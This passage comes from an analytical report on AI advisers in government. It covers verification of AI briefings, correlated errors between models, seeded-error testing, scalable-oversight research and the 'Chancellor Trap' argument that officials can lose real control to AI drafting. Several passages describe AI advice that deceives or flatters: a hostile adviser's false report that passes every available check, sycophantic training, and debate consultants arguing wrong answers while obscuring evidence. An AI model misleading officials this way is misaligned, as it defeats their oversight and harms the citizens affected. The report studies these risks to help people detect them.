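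Oberman's model assumes that the official's ability to decide alone stays the same, so it leaves out loss of skill. Neither a cap nor a reset would restore lost skill. An official can stop following an adviser immediately, but if he has not estimated the cost of a flood barrier for five years, he may need months of practice before his own estimate is worth using.

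## Limits on independent verification

Independent verification means checking whether advice is right without relying on the AI that gave it, its supplier or its sources. In the flood-budget example, an engineer could check the £1.2 billion figure by costing the works from local surveys.

Advice can be hard to produce but easy to verify. Suppose an AI adviser reads 300 acts of parliament and reports that a clause in a draft flood bill contradicts a section of an older drainage act, citing both. Nobody in the ministry has noticed, so the adviser has a large information advantage. But a lawyer can read the two passages and confirm the conflict in ten minutes.

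Advice can also be impossible to verify in time even when the adviser has no information advantage. Suppose the minister asks a model how moving homes off a flood plain will affect local employment in twenty years. Officials have the same studies as the model and know the town better, but nobody can check the forecast before the minister has to decide.

Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that someone who hires a specialist can never fully check the specialist's work. They add that anyone who needs perfect monitoring might as well do the task himself. This is true of a complete check, since the lawyer who reads two passages still doesn't know whether the adviser missed another conflict elsewhere in the 300 acts. But he has verified the claim the minister will act on, with far less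 work than finding the conflict himself would have taken.

### Claims officials can check now, later or never

A single briefing usually mixes claims of different kinds, as in this invented example.

| Statement in a flood briefing | When someone can check it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The last flood caused £340 million of damage | Now | Read the damage report and the insurers' records |
| Building costs will rise by 6% next year | In a year | Compare the forecast with published prices |
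| A higher wall will save 40 lives over fifty years | Only partly, even after fifty years | Nobody can observe the same town without the wall |
| Saving lives matters more than protecting property | Never | No evidence settles it |

Officials need to check even simple claims, such as legal citations. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or did not exist. The models had no internet access, so tools that look up the law should do better, but the paper cites an earlier American study in which commercial legal tools that look up sources still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

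The tone of an answer did not indicate whether it was accurate. In the Colombian test, models that addressed the question more directly tended to be less correct (a rank correlation of −0.46). An official who judges a briefing by whether it answers the question could therefore prefer a less accurate model.

Claims about the future are harder to check, and some can never be checked. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that when language models simulate a population, researchers can't validate the simulation by checking its predictions, because nobody observes the outcomes of policies a government didn't choose. They also warn that an imperfect result, once it enters the official record, can become the baseline for calibrating later models. A later model that agrees with it would then seem to confirm it without adding evidence.

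Calculations can hide value judgements. Suppose two flood walls cost the same. Wall A would prevent £60 million of damage and save 2 lives, and wall B would prevent £40 million of damage and save 10 lives. If the adviser values a life at £2 million, wall A is worth £64 million and wall B £60 million. At £3 million a life, wall A is worth £66 million and wall B £70 million. The recommendation switches from A to B when the value of a life rises above £2.5 million. Even if engineers verified every figure for damage and deaths, the minister would still have to decide how much a life is worth. Luo and colleagues warn that simulations can also turn political questions into technical ones and move authority to the people who build the model.

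### What makes a check independent

A check can lack independence because it uses the same sources as the advice being checked. If a model and a consultant both take their damage estimates from the same faulty report, their agreement is not evidence that the estimates are right. The choice of reviewer can also compromise a check. Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, especially if they have an interest in the result. For example, a ministry that wants a higher flood budget has a reason to choose a reviewer who favors building flood walls.

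A reviewer's independence also depends on what the reviewer has already seen. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) distinguishes several ways an AI review can be independent of the system that wrote a document. The reviewer may start a new session without seeing the conversation that produced the document, have no memory of earlier reviews, not be subordinate to the writer, or be a different model, and these can be combined. A new session of the same model still has the same training and may have the same gaps in its knowledge.

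Officials can rarely verify advice by examining how the model produced it. Dowding and Taylor describe three obstacles: suppliers keep details secret, most users lack the technical training to understand them, and large models are too complex even for experts to follow. A supplier could remove the first by giving auditors access, and a ministry could reduce the second by hiring specialists, but neither step would make a model's billions of calculations comprehensible. Auditing a model's aims is difficult for the same reason, so officials mostly have to test the advice itself.

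### How often models make the same mistake

Asking a second company's model seems an easy way to get an independent check. It works only if the two models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a separate set of 349 models, tested on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

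Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Some pairs were almost identical. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A ministry therefore can't assume that two models with different names and suppliers are independent.

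Newer models also share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses to a prompt was better and compared their choices with reference answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of one set of 400 pairs. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

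Suppose a ministry uses one of these models to check another, and each is wrong in 8% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 4.9% of cases, so the second model shares about 62% of the first model's errors and can catch at most 38% of them by disagreeing. It could catch 92% if the errors were independent.

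Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three models, this gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Unanimous agreement among them is therefore much weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

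Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because a wrong reference answer marks every model that chose correctly as wrong. This matters most for very accurate models, which have few other errors. Choosing the better of two responses also differs from checking a flood budget. But *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar problem on tests of language inference. Nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent judges, and models beyond the fifth added almost no benefit.

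A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In the Colombian test, the majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but an official who didn't know the law could not have told which model was right. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

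Mixing stronger and weaker models makes a panel more independent, though not always more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of smaller, openly available models. Adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, because the smaller models made more mistakes. On a second set of questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel did better than those three.

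### A second model as the checker

Song measured what a second model adds by using seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in material to test whether reviewers find them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of software, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. New sessions of Claude and models from other companies then reviewed the pieces.

In the main comparison, one Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), because 35 errors appeared in both reviews. Two Claude reviews together found only 64 (42.7%). If the Claude and GPT-5.4 reviews had been independent, together they would have found about 64% of the errors on average, so they missed more of the same errors than chance would predict.

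The advantage may come from GPT-5.4 being better at reviewing rather than from using a different model. A single GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews. On the 29 documents where all the reviews worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

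The reviewing models were much better at finding false statements than missing material. GPT-5.4, when it also saw the original request, found 58% of factual errors but only 21% of missing functions. Claude found 48% and 19%. If the same holds for policy briefings, a second model is more likely to catch a wrong damage figure than to notice that a briefing never mentions moving homes.

The second model can also create work. Most of the problems the reviewers reported did not match a planted error, although some may have been real faults in the original documents. Reviewers from other companies sometimes flagged features or tools as nonexistent, probably because they had no information about them. An AI checker might similarly reject a correct reference to a law passed after its training ended.

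Song's study is a single-author preprint that used a program rather than a person to determine which errors the reviewers had found. Across repetitions, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%, so the figures in the main comparison are near the favourable end of both ranges.

A second model can sometimes catch the first model's errors without being more capable. According to *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a model of the same size from another family detected errors on multiple-choice knowledge questions as well as a much stronger model did. A stronger checker helped more when the model had to recall an answer without being given options. A ministry may therefore be able to use a second model of similar size to check which of four legal categories applies to a case, but need a stronger one to check an answer to an open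 question about how a flood levy would work.

### Human reviewers

Human review is useful only if reviewers know enough to find errors and take the time to look. The Los Angeles caseworkers described earlier often accepted wrong suggestions on easy questions that colleagues without a chatbot answered correctly. They could probably have found these errors, but they seem to have relied on the suggestions instead of using their own judgement to check them.

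Careful review by experts can also miss obvious mistakes. A legal assistant, a specialist and a committee reviewed the questions in the Colombian test and edited 93% of them at least once, but one answer option still read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers noticed the error when they examined the questions that almost every model had got wrong. People wrote these questions, so the example does not measure how well experts review AI output.

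Checking also uses up the time that AI saves. The British trial in 12 departments found an average saving of 26 minutes a day. If an official needs five minutes to look up and read each cited passage, checking six citations would take 30 minutes. The experiments with caseworkers and cadets measured answers to short questions, not the time officials need to review a briefing. A ministry that promises human review would have to measure that time itself, as well as the errors that remain after review.

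Research on "scalable oversight" studies how a less capable judge can supervise a more capable AI system. In one method, called consultancy, one AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. In another, called debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

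A minister with one AI adviser is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy experiment. The main difference is that these consultants were told to defend a wrong answer, while most wrong advice is accidental. The experiments are therefore better evidence about an adviser whose objective conflicts with the minister's than about one that only makes mistakes.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested people on questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries before and after a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The study compared participants with their own earlier beliefs, so part of the gain may have come from receiving any information at all, rather than from hearing two sides. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the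 study's own test does not support its claim that the benefit carried over (p = 1.0).

In the same study, debate made weaker AI judges more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about debate when weaker judges grade a stronger model's answers during training. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average when two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of debating. Two stronger judges did slightly worse with this method, perhaps because they could learn more from a direct argument. The best format for a minister may therefore depend on how well they understand the subject.

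Supervision becomes harder as the difference in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gave AI systems ratings like those of chess players and estimated how often weaker systems would successfully oversee stronger ones. In chess, a player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about 10 of every 11 points. With a gap of that size in general ability, the estimated success rate for oversight was 51.7% in debate, but only 10.0% in a task about hidden flaws in computer code and 9.4% in wargames. The rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger.

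These estimates come from games between AI systems, and a human official has advantages that the weaker AI lacked, such as being able to call the engineer who built the wall. Verification can also be easier than the difference in ability suggests, as with the legal conflict that a lawyer confirmed in ten minutes. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, the reliability of a check depends on how often it passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. If the first rate is 20% and the second is 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time. Three checks would reduce this limit to 2.7% if their failures were independent, which would not be true of three readings of the same misleading table.

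### Why public bodies find model outputs hard to test

A ministry needs questions with known good answers to test an AI adviser before using it. Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, reports that British public bodies often lack such questions. Jeni Tennison chairs the panel, which advises the Government Digital Service on the use of AI. She writes that the outputs of language models are hard to evaluate even when a system retrieves authoritative documents before answering, especially without past examples of well-answered queries.

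Even when a model retrieves the right document, it may misread it or leave out an exception. Suppose a farmer asks whether he can claim a flood grant for a barn. The model finds the official guidance and answers yes, but misses a rule that excludes buildings like his that were put up after 2012. A tester who checks only that the guidance is genuine would pass this answer, but comparing it with a correct answer would reveal the error.

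Creating such a collection takes a lot of work. The Colombian researchers collected 1,084 questions, ran five workshops and used three specialist evaluators, yet most areas of law still had only one. A ministry would also have to update its answers whenever the rules changed. Past letters to the public take less work to collect, but they include the department's own mistakes, and a model that repeated those mistakes would score well.

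Tennison argues that warning users not to rely on an answer might be enough for a private company but not for a public body, because wrong advice can harm citizens and reduce trust in public services. Her panel advises projects but has no power to certify that a public body is using AI responsibly.

### The Chancellor Trap

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials can lose effective control to AI systems while keeping the formal right to decide. Niu attributes this to a "verification gap". Approving a polished draft takes much less work than reconstructing the evidence behind it, so power moves to whatever selects the documents and writes the draft. Aghion and Tirole draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority. Niu adds that the same process can hide failures from the public.

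Niu compares AI systems with three institutions from imperial China. In the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. He later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer, and the rest became too frightened to contradict him. Niu likens this to training that rewards a model for agreeing with people. The comparison is loose. Such training penalises the model, so a sycophantic model is more like the frightened officials than like Zhao Gao.

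In the Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs began as messengers and gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first. Niu compares them to software that selects documents for a language model to summarise. The comparison fits because an official who reads only the summary may never learn what the software excluded. Niu proposes that such systems record which documents they retrieved but left out, and why. Reviewers could then see whether the software repeatedly excludes, for example, reports that oppose flood walls. The record would not reveal reports that the search never retrieved.

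In the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a proposed reply to each document, and the emperor approved or rewrote it. He had too many documents to reconsider each one, so the draft usually became the decision. An official who signs AI drafts is the modern parallel. Niu also cites *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 American court case in which a lawyer submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer could easily have looked them up, so the case shows a failure to verify, which is a different problem from advice that nobody can check.

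These comparisons illustrate how control could shift, but are not evidence that it has. Niu also analyses data from ten wealthy democracies between 2016 and 2024. The outcome is whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, contains any incident for a country in a given year. The main explanatory variable is the country's score on the United Nations' index of online government services in the previous year. Niu compares each country with itself over time and allows for a general trend.

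A rise of 0.1 in the online services index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country had any recorded incident in a given year. This result, from 80 observations, was statistically significant only at the 10% level. A different statistical model gave a result significant at the 5% level, but it could use only the six countries whose incident record changed during the period.

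Niu interprets the pattern as a sign that digital administrations absorb failures before the public sees them. Recorded failures can fall either because fewer failures occur or because a smaller share become public. Suppose a country has 100 failures a year and 20 become public. If only 10 become public after it digitises its services, it may have cut failures to 50, or it may still have 100 and conceal more of them. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish these explanations.

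Other features of the data weaken the concealment explanation. The database includes failures by private companies as well as governments, and it is not obvious how a better website for paying taxes would help conceal a crash involving a private company's self-driving car. The United Nations also publishes its index only every two years, so the 80 annual observations contain fewer real changes than their number implies.

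The rate of incidents per million people did not fall measurably as online services improved. Niu presents this result as the effect on the number of incidents once at least one has become public, but the calculation uses all 80 observations, so it appears to include years without any incidents. If digital administration hid failures in general, the overall rate should have fallen too. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out such a fall, but it does not support the theory.

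Niu also points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which automated systems harmed many people in highly digitised countries before the failures became widely known. These cases show that serious harm can occur while there is little public record of it, but not how often this happens, since researchers know about them only because they became public.

A better test would count failures whether or not they were publicized. For example, auditors could recheck a random sample of decisions in several countries every year. If the share of wrong decisions stayed the same while public reports fell, that would support Niu's explanation. If both fell, the administrations would probably have become safer.

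### Measuring verification with seeded errors

A ministry can measure its own verification by multiplying coverage by detection. Coverage is the share of AI briefings that someone checks. Detection is the share of errors that the checkers find in those briefings, which the ministry can estimate by planting errors. If staff check 30% of briefings and find 55% of seeded errors, they catch

0.30 × 0.55 = 16.5% of errors.

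The other 83.5% of errors reach the official. Even perfect checkers would catch only 30% unless they checked more briefings. Mandatory human review, like that at the Department for Business and Trade, should bring the share of briefings checked close to 100%, but checkers could still catch few of the errors. They can also miss a larger share of errors if the same staff have to check three times as many briefings.

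The calculation assumes that checked and unchecked briefings have the same number of errors on average. If staff instead check the riskiest 30% of briefings, which contain 60% of all errors, and catch 55% of the errors in them, they catch 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of all errors. A ministry can test the assumption by carefully checking a random sample of the briefings that staff left unchecked.

Errors planted to test a review also have to resemble real ones. In Song's study, GPT-5.4 found 58% of factual errors and 21% of missing functions. A test with equal numbers of each would give a detection rate of about 40%, but if nine in ten real errors were omissions, the detection rate for real errors would be about 25%. A ministry should therefore plant missing options and hidden assumptions as well as wrong figures, and report the detection rate for each type separately.

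The ministry also needs enough seeded errors to estimate the detection rate precisely. If checkers find 22 of 40 seeded errors, the detection rate is 55%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 70%. With coverage of 30%, the ministry might be catching between 12% and 21% of errors. With 400 seeded errors and the same detection rate, the interval would narrow to about 50% to 60%.

The ministry should also count false alarms, because a checker who objected to every sentence would find every error. The checkers should not know which briefings contain seeded errors, or they may read those more carefully than usual. Someone else has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove any the checkers miss before the minister sees the briefing.

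The same test can show whether a second checker is worth having. Suppose human checkers find 55% of seeded errors and an AI checker finds 40%. If they find errors independently, together they will find 1 − 0.45 × 0.60 = 73%. If the AI finds only errors that the human checkers also find, the total stays at 55%. The ministry can learn which case is closer to the truth by giving the human checkers and the AI the same briefings.

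Seeded errors can test only claims whose right answer someone already knows. A ministry can change a damage figure or remove an option, but it can't plant a known error in a forecast of employment in twenty years, because nobody knows the correct forecast. It also can't plant one in a value judgement. A detection rate of 55% applies only to the parts of a briefing that someone could check now, and the minister may be relying on the other parts.

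## How the four conditions combine into risk

A condition that does little harm alone can do a lot of harm when combined with others. A river database has an information advantage over every minister, but it doesn't affect a budget if nobody uses it to set that budget. A chatbot that always favours expensive property does no damage if officials ignore it or catch the error.

### The joint argument

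In the flood-budget example, the argument that the four conditions together create risk runs as follows.

1. The adviser draws on river records and damage estimates that the minister has not seen, so nothing he already knows tells him that £1.2 billion is wrong.
2. He sets the budget at £1.2 billion because of the advice, and would otherwise have chosen £800 million.
3. Nobody finds out by independent means whether the figure is right before the ministry spends the money.
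4. The advice systematically favours protecting expensive property, but the minister's task is to protect lives.
5. The budget therefore shifts towards protecting expensive property, and nobody corrects it.

Besides the principal–agent problem, the argument draws on research into how people take advice and on research into auditing and oversight.

### An illustrative model

A small model can show how much each condition matters. It is an invention for illustration, not a published result. The right policy is a number from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for a flood budget of £2 billion. The model has four quantities:

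- s² is the variance of the official's own estimate around the right answer. The adviser knows the right answer, so a larger s² means a larger information advantage.
- b is the tilt, the amount by which the advice departs from the right answer.
- w is the weight that the official gives to the advice, from 0 (he ignores it) to 1 (he adopts it).
- v is the probability that a check finds the right answer in time, in which case the official uses it and loses nothing.

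If no check succeeds, the official's error is (1 − w) times his own error plus w times the tilt. His own errors average zero, so the expected squared error has only two parts, and

expected loss = (1 − v) × [(1 − w)²s² + w²b²].

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) similarly represents trust as the precision a person attributes to a source. This precision determines how much weight the person gives the source relative to other advisers and their own judgement.

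The part of the loss due to the conflict of objective is (1 − v)w²b². It disappears if the official ignores the advice (w = 0), if the advice has no tilt (b = 0), or if a check always finds the truth (v = 1). The information advantage affects this part indirectly, by giving the official a good reason to raise w.

Suppose the official knows the size of the tilt but not its direction, so he cannot simply subtract it. A higher w reduces the loss from his own ignorance and increases the loss from the tilt. The total is smallest where these two effects balance, which happens when (1 − w)s² = wb², or

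w = s² / (s² + b²).

With a tilt of £400 million (b = 0.2), an official whose own estimates are typically wrong by £200 million (s² = 0.01) should give the advice a weight of 0.2. An official who knows only that the right budget is between zero and £2 billion (s² = 1/12) should give it a weight of 0.68. The second official's loss from the tilt is 0.018, about eleven times the first official's 0.0016. He is still right to rely on the advice more, because the advice reduces his total loss from 0.083 to 0.027. A larger information advantage therefore justifies more reliance but also increases what the official can lose from the tilt.

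*Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds a similar pattern in an analysis of how accurate people are with AI advice. Taking more of the advice helps when the AI is much more accurate than the person, and rejecting more of it helps when the AI is less accurate.

Advice is worse than none if the expected loss with it exceeds (1 − v)s², the official's expected loss when w = 0. This happens when w is more than twice the best weight. The table assumes s² = 1/12 and no successful checks, so the loss without advice is 0.083.

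| Tilt, b | Best weight | Loss at the best weight | Advice does harm above | Loss at a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (£200 million) | 0.89 | 0.009 | No weight | 0.009 |
| 0.2 (£400 million) | 0.68 | 0.027 | No weight | 0.033 |
| 0.4 (£800 million) | 0.34 | 0.055 | 0.68 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 (£1 billion) | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.50 | 0.203 |

An official who gives the advice a weight of 0.9 gains a great deal if the tilt is 0.1, but would be better off without an adviser if the tilt is 0.4. His behaviour is the same in both cases, so a ministry that measured only dependence could not tell whether the advice was helping.

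The official may not even know how large the tilt is. *Truth and Deception* (2026) notes that an agent's general propensity to give biased advice may not be fully observable. If tilts of 0.1 and 0.4 seem equally likely, the official should replace b² with the average of their squares, 0.085, and the best weight is then about 0.5. That weight is too low for the smaller tilt and too high for the larger one, but the advice still helps in both cases.

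Knowing which way an adviser leans would help the official more, but the adviser may not reveal it. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies advisers who each know privately which way they lean and who can disclose or withhold evidence. If disclosure is costly, an adviser withholds a certain range of evidence whichever way it leans, so its silence does not by itself reveal the direction. In Crawford and Sobel's model, by contrast, the official knows the direction, and the adviser's messages become vague as a result.

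A check reduces both parts of the loss by the same proportion. It can make bad advice worthwhile only if it would not have happened without the advice. Suppose the tilt is 0.4, the weight is 0.9, and the check is possible only because the advice cites documents that a lawyer can read. The check must then find the right answer at least 36% of the time to reduce the loss from 0.130 to 0.083, the loss without advice. If staff would have made the same check anyway, it would have reduced the loss without advice too, so the advice is still worse than none unless the check always succeeds.

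### Whether each condition is necessary

Dependence is by definition necessary for risk, because advice cannot make a decision worse if no output could have changed that decision. But an official who ignores a briefing may forward it to a colleague who follows it, so this condition has to cover everyone whose choices affect the outcome.

AI advice can create risk even without an information advantage, since the Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong suggestions even on easy questions. In the model, an official with perfect knowledge (s² = 0) who still gives the advice some weight loses (1 − v)w²b², with no offsetting benefit. An information advantage makes reliance reasonable. A ministry can tell a well-informed official to trust his own judgement, but the same instruction would make a poorly informed official's decisions worse.

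AI advice can create risk even when it can be checked, as the invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* showed. The risk therefore depends on the chance that someone finds the error in time, which is low when a check is impossible and also when staff are too busy to make an easy one.

The most serious objection to the conflict-of-objective condition is that plain error can do harm without any conflict. The model supports this objection. If the adviser has no tilt but makes random errors with variance e², then e² replaces b² in the formula. For a single decision, random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 cause the same expected loss as a tilt of 0.4.

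Over many decisions, a constant bias produces a much larger total error than independent errors of the same size. Suppose a ministry makes 100 decisions and each is wrong by £1 million. If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, most of them cancel, and the total is typically wrong by √100 × £1 million = £10 million. If every error is in the same direction, the total is wrong by 100 × £1 million = £100 million.

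This comparison applies only to harms that add up, such as overspending or a transfer from one group to another, and not to errors that each do separate damage. A town whose wall is too low gains nothing from another town's unnecessarily high wall, and the sum of the 100 squared errors is 1 in both cases.

Errors may also fail to cancel even though nobody benefits from them. If one model advises on all 100 decisions, the same gap in its knowledge can affect many of them. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors, the total is typically wrong by

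0.1 × √(100 + 100 × 99 × 0.3) ≈ 5.5,

which is more than half the effect of a constant tilt. At a correlation of 1, the effect is the same as that of a tilt.

*The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes a human example of a shared error. Before the Yom Kippur War of October 1973, Israel had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Its intelligence service assumed that Egypt would not attack before achieving air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone, so it gave too little weight to contrary evidence. The analysts shared their government's goal of predicting any attack, but still failed to predict this one.

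Serious harm, even harm that accumulates, can therefore occur without a conflict of objective. But a conflict shows who gains from an error, and makes the error likely to continue because they have a reason to defend it. A supplier that profits from high flood walls, for example, has less reason to correct a model that exaggerates flood risk than to correct one that confuses feet with metres.

### Whether all four conditions suffice

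Advice can help even when all four conditions hold. With a tilt of 0.1, a weight of 0.9 and no way to check the advice, the adviser knows more than the official, largely determines the decision and favours the wrong outcome, but still reduces the official's expected loss by 89%. When all four conditions hold, part of the remaining loss always comes from the conflict. Whether the official would be better off without the advice depends on how strongly each condition holds.

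The result also depends on the official's own bias, which the model sets to zero. Suppose a minister who dislikes spending usually sets flood budgets £200 million too low, and his adviser recommends £200 million too much. If the minister gives the advice a weight of 0.5, the two biases cancel on average. Correcting only the adviser's bias would leave the minister's budgets £100 million too low.

A ministry should also compare the AI with the adviser it would otherwise use. If an engineering firm that builds walls would recommend spending £400 million too much, an AI that recommends spending £200 million too much is an improvement, if it is no worse in other ways. Some decisions matter so little that a large bias is harmless, as when an AI adviser always favours one of two equally good meeting venues.

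### How the conditions affect one another

Another objection is that the four conditions affect one another, so a ministry cannot treat them as separate factors. They do interact. The model shows that a greater information advantage makes it sensible for an official to depend more on an adviser. A greater advantage can also worsen the conflict between them. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (2022) finds that learning more can give an adviser a stronger incentive to misreport when its disagreement with the official depends on the facts. For example, an adviser that wants every town to have a wall has no reason to mislead the minister until it learns that a particular town does not need one.

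Public information can also change the size of the conflict. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), an expert and a decision-maker weigh demand differently, and neither observes it directly. A published report reduces the decision-maker's uncertainty about demand, but if it raises expected demand, it also widens the gap between what the two want. Publishing more data may therefore help an official less than it seems to.

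Dependence can reduce verification even when the advice is unbiased and the official is rational. Suppose a town is equally likely to need a wall or not, and a wrong decision costs £10 million. A survey would settle the question for £1.5 million. Without advice, the official expects to lose £5 million by guessing, so he orders the survey and always decides correctly. If he follows an AI adviser that is right 90% of the time, he expects to lose only £1 million, so he skips the survey. This saves money on average, but he makes the wrong decision in one case in ten.

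In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study this effect in a more general model, where the effort needed for further research is not fixed but depends on how much uncertainty the research removes. They measure only the quality of the final decision, not the effort the advice saves. They find that AI advice never makes decisions worse on average when there are only two possible states of the world, but it can when there are three.

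In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment greatly helps patients with a severe condition, slightly helps low-risk patients and harms a group who should not receive it. A doctor without AI advice would order tests before treating anyone. Advice can make the doctor confident enough to skip the tests, even though they would have improved the decision. With four possible patient states, advice can also direct the doctor's attention away from the distinctions that matter most. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever harmful advice is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them. A moderately good adviser may therefore do more harm than a poor or an excellent one.

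The conflict of objective can also reduce verification. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research that found people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A minister is therefore likely to scrutinize an AI adviser less when its advice is tilted toward what he hopes to hear.

An adviser with different aims might also give false advice that passes the available checks. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider a risky treatment that works for 40 patients in every 100. A correct treatment scores 1, an unnecessary one scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. Without further information, the best choice is to treat nobody, because treating all 100 would score 40 − 60 = −20. An AI then receives new data that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60, and it reports how many in each group need treatment.

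Suppose the 40 patients who need treatment are exactly the smaller group. An AI that shares the decision-maker's aims reports this, and the score is 40. A hostile AI instead reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the 60 patients in the larger group do, which matches the known total of 40. The decision-maker then treats all 60, none of whom need it, and the score is −60. If these are the only two possibilities, using the AI is better than treating nobody only when the chance that it shares the decision-maker's aims is above 60%.

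More information makes the AI more useful if its aims are right and more harmful if they are wrong. Fudenberg and Liang assume the worst possible adviser, one that knows the truth and wants the opposite of what the decision-maker does. A model slightly biased toward one supplier would do much less damage. But their example shows that advice can agree with every figure a ministry has and still be wrong about whom to help.

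Dependence can even affect the size of the tilt. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* models an adviser that has its own target and sets its recommendation according to the weight it expects to receive. For example, if the minister's own figure is £800 million, the adviser's target is £1.2 billion and its weight is 0.5, it will recommend £1.6 billion, so that the average of the two figures is £1.2 billion. Giving such an adviser less weight helps only if the minister reduces the weight more than the adviser expects. The effect can also run from tilt to dependence, as in Oberman's model, where an adviser that seeks approval can build up an official's reliance over time.

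A ministry can still measure each condition separately, but because of these links it should not multiply the averages. Suppose that, with a tilt of 0.4, half of its decisions have a weight of 0.9 and no checks, and the other half have a weight of 0.1 and checks that succeed 80% of the time. The average weight is 0.5 and checks fail 60% of the time on average, so multiplying the averages gives a loss from the conflict of 0.6 × 0.5² × 0.4² = 0.024. The true average loss is 0.065, nearly three times as large, because officials follow the advice most where nobody checks it.

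### Other ways to divide the problem

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) also starts from the principal–agent problem but divides it into three difficulties. Assessability is whether people can understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. Dependency is whether a government can still reverse its use of AI after its own expertise has declined. Contestability is whether anyone can challenge a decision.

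Assessability overlaps with independent verification, but one can be present without the other. A lawyer can check a citation without understanding the model that produced it, and an engineer might understand a simple formula that forecasts employment in twenty years without being able to test the forecast. Dependency in this sense means an institution's reliance over years, so a ministry with little of it could still base tomorrow's budget on a chatbot's advice. The four conditions leave out contestability, which protects citizens rather than the official. A family that loses a benefit because of biased advice needs a way to appeal, whatever the official knew.

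Wuttke and colleagues do not treat conflict of objective as a separate difficulty, although they accept that biased data or badly defined goals can make an AI's output diverge from what the government wants. They suggest that using AI in government may lead to "failure by success", in which early efficiency gains encourage wider use and hide the gradual loss of control.

A survey experiment with 1,198 participants in Britain tested how people react to these difficulties. Each participant read three descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions, people did the work. In others, an AI did it, with benefits such as greater efficiency, and some of these AI descriptions included an extra paragraph about one of the three difficulties.

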